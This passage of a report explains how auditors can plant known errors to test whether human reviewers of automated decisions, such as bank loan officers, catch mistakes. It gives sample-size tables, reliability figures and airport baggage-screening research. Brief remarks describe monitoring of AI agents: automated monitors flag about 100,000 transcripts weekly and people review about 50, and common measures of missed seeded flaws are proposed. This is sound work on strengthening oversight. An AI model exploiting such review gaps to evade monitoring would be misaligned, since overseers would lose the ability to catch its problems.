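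The auditor could ask experts to re-examine some of the files. In a sample of 100 overrides, they should find about 14 correct for the typical reviewer and about two for the random one. Missed errors are much harder to find. The typical reviewer missed 120 among 9,430 confirmed files, so a random sample of 300 of those files would contain about four. With so few, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate would run from about 20% to about 70%, and the bank would have paid for 300 expert reviews without learning whether its own review was poor or fairly good.

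### How many planted errors a test needs

In a seeded-error test, the auditor places known mistakes among the real files and counts how many the officers catch. The auditor doesn't have to search for the errors, so the test needs far fewer files.

If an officer's true detection rate is p, and she catches each planted error independently of the others, she will catch all n with probability pⁿ. A perfect score therefore supports a detection rate above p with 95% confidence only if pⁿ is at most 0.05. For a rate of 80%, this takes 14 planted errors, since 0.8¹⁴ is 0.044 while 0.8¹³ is 0.055. For 90%, it takes 29.

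The test has to be longer if the auditor allows misses:

| Detection rate to support | Errors needed with no miss | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 9 | 14 | 19 |
| 80% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |

An officer who misses one of 14 errors has caught 93% of them, but that result supports only the conclusion that her true catch rate is above 70%. The auditor cannot solve this by adding eight more errors, for a total of 22. If he does so whenever an officer misses one, an officer whose true rate is only 80% will pass about 7% of the time, more than the 5% he was willing to accept. He has to set both the number of errors and the number of misses allowed in advance.

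Good officers will also often fail short tests. An officer who catches 90% of errors on average will catch all 14 only 23% of the time. If the test has 30 errors and permits two misses, she will pass 41% of the time. A failed test therefore means only that the officer hasn't proven an 80% catch rate, and a regulator would need stronger evidence to conclude that her rate is lower.

A desk's overall detection rate is a poor measure of any one officer's performance. If four officers catch everything and the fifth approves every case she sees, the desk's detection rate is 80%. Anthropic's test of permission prompts gave each person one dangerous command, which was enough to estimate the group's detection rate to within about two percentage points but provided almost no information about any individual tester.

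Planted errors don't measure false alarms, so the auditor also needs files that he knows are correct. If the officers raise no false alarms on 59 correct files, this supports a false-alarm rate below 5%. That may not be low enough, because the typical reviewer in the table above would have to stay below about 0.8% to reduce errors. Supporting that figure takes more than 370 correct files with no false alarms.

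If software decides which cases a person sees, the auditor should plant the errors before that step, so that he tests the software and the reviewers together. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, notes that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers. In an extreme example, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' activity a week, of which people review about 50. Those people could judge all 50 perfectly and never see the most serious problem.

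### What airports have learned from planted images

Airports have tested their baggage screeners in this way for more than 20 years. With threat image projection (TIP), the X-ray system inserts a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener suspects something, she presses a button, and the system immediately shows her whether the item was fake. If it was, she examines the bag again without it. The idea is older than airport screening. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace it to a 1964 text by Broadbent, who discussed it for radar monitoring and industrial inspection.

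Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners' scores on the planted images predicted how well they did in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. This is encouraging for other seeded-error tests, but it comes from a single airport. An earlier study cited in the paper found only a moderate correlation in one set of data and none in another.

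About 100 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was random error. This held only when the images were hard enough that screeners missed more than 10% of them on average. The 100 images exceed the 29 errors calculated above because telling individuals apart is harder than showing that one rate exceeds a minimum.

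A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first indication. If the result has consequences for the person, Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. The standard formula for this, which they found to fit their data, is

r₂ = kr₁ / (1 + (k − 1)r₁)

where r₁ is the present reliability and r₂ is the reliability of a test k times as long. By this formula, reaching 0.8 takes about 170 images and reaching 0.9 about 390.

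The airport planted images in 2.9% of bags. At that rate, a loan officer with 40 files a day would see just over one planted error a day. The whole desk would see 29 a week, but each officer would need about four months to reach 100 and well over a year to reach 390. So the bank could find out quickly whether its loan desk catches errors, but it should be slow to discipline an officer over her score. EU rules require extra training when an airport screener's score falls below a threshold, which is a sensible response to an uncertain measurement.

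Data protection regulators now suggest similar tests for people who review algorithms. The Dutch draft describes recurring "mystery-shopping", in which a company introduces misleading data or outputs and checks whether reviewers detect them. Digital Government's notice *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (July 2025) reports that the Dutch authority has since developed its guidelines. The ICO lists mystery shopping as an optional measure. Neither the Dutch draft nor the ICO's toolkit specifies how many errors to plant or sets a pass mark.

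### Making the test realistic and safe

Reviewers may recognise planted cases as tests. Buser and colleagues cite a study in which screeners judged about a third of the planted images in cabin baggage to look unrealistic. A bank would have the same problem if every fictional applicant in its tests had a round-number salary and no credit history.

A better method is to start from a real case. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgment in science, begins by establishing the right answer independently, keeping a verified copy and introducing a single known change. The auditor could take a closed file that two experts agree should have led to a loan, then change the system's income figure from €3,200 to €2,300 and its recommendation to "refuse". The payslip would still show €3,200. The auditor could later check the log to see whether officers spent longer on planted files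 than on similar real ones, which would suggest they had spotted the test. It also helps to replace some of the files regularly, as the airport did with at least 10% of its images every year.

The protocol also compares how many planted errors the officers catch under normal conditions and in an explicit audit. If they catch half on an ordinary day and nearly all when told to look for mistakes, they have the skill but are not using it, perhaps for lack of time, so more training would do little good.

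The timing of the test matters because people are worse at spotting things that rarely occur. Planting errors all year gives officers more errors to find and may keep them alert, which is one reason airports do it. A bank that plants errors only during the week of the audit would overstate how well its officers usually catch them, because they would see more errors than usual that week.

The planted errors may also be too easy to catch. The 95% confidence applies only to errors like the planted ones, so a test using misplaced decimal points doesn't show whether officers notice an outdated employment record. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) recommends using a large library of items that represents what screeners have to find, and considering how difficult each item is. The bank could base its library on past errors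 revealed by complaints, but the library would still omit the kinds of error that nobody has noticed yet.

The test must not harm customers. If an officer confirms a planted refusal, the software has to stop the letter from being sent. No real applicant should be waiting for the outcome, which is a good reason to use fictional applicants or altered copies of closed files with the personal details removed. For an AI agent that pays suppliers, a planted payment could go to an account the company controls. Real customers would still be slightly affected, since planting errors at the airport's rate would add about 3% to the officers' workload.

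### Cases with no agreed right answer

An auditor of hiring decisions can't always plant a "wrong" recommendation, but he can plant factual errors. He might put another person's work history in a candidate's profile, or leave out a qualification that is in the CV. A recruiter should notice these errors whatever she thinks makes a good employee.

An auditor can measure how much a system's recommendations influence recruiters without deciding whether the recruiters or the system are right. Suppose the auditor shows 200 closed applications to a group of recruiters. For each application, a random half of the group sees the recommendation "invite" and the other half sees "reject". If they invite 80% of candidates in the first case and 30% in the second, the recommendation alone has shifted the invitation rate by 50 percentage points. Some influence is reasonable if the system is good, but a shift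 of 95 points would mean that the recruiters contribute almost nothing.

The Dutch draft suggests regularly having reviewers make a decision without the algorithm. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends that a reviewer record her own judgment before she sees the machine's, and that the organisation track how often the two differ. This would produce a continuous measure of independence, though it adds work to every case. The measure also shows only that reviewers disagree with the system, and a biased recruiter may disagree with a fair system. To look for bias, the auditor could vary the candidate's gender on otherwise identical applications and see whether the recruiters' decisions change.

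### Who should test

The company has the best access to the system, so it can plant errors every day and fix a bad screen the same week, and it knows which mistakes the system tends to make. But it has a reason to choose easy errors, since a poor result could count against it. *Beyond accuracy* recommends recording who justifies an assessment and who can scrutinise it, though it accepts that a public body may hold both roles. A bank could at least separate the two roles internally. In the Dutch consultation, a few respondents suggested that the data protection officer could help supervise human intervention, according to the authority's *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025). The GDPR protects these officers from dismissal for doing their job, which makes them more independent than the head of lending, but they may not know what a wrong loan decision looks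 like.

Paid auditors are further removed from the bank's daily work and can compare the bank with their other clients. If their contract lets them read the bank's policies but not plant errors, they can only report on the policies. The bank also chooses and pays them, so they may hesitate to design a test that it will fail. A public register of AI auditors, as California's AB 1405 proposes, would not change that.

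A regulator doesn't depend on the bank for its fee and can demand records that the bank would prefer to keep, but its capacity is limited. The ICO's inquiry covered 30 employers in about ten months, and an inspector who visits the loan desk once every few years cannot measure how its officers usually perform. A regulator can, however, make different companies' results comparable. Pistillo and colleagues note that AI companies now report voluntarily on their internal use of agents, each with its own metrics. They propose common measures, including the share of seeded flaws that AI monitors and human reviewers miss.

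A court is independent of both sides and can obtain evidence that no auditor would see, such as UnitedHealth's pay records for its medical directors. But a court usually becomes involved years after the decisions, when it is too late to test the reviewers by planting errors in their cases. It has to rely on the records the company kept or on experts who re-examine old files.

Banks could copy the way UK airports divide the work of testing. *Threat image projection (TIP) library software* (2025), a British government page, lists the image libraries approved for screening equipment in the UK. An airport can run the test all day but cannot use easy images of its own. A financial regulator could likewise maintain a library of faulty loan files and require banks to plant them throughout the year. Paid auditors would check that nobody had removed the difficult files or warned the officers. The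 regulator would have to keep the library secret and up to date. Each bank would also need to add errors typical of its own system, because a file that causes errors in one model may not cause them in another.
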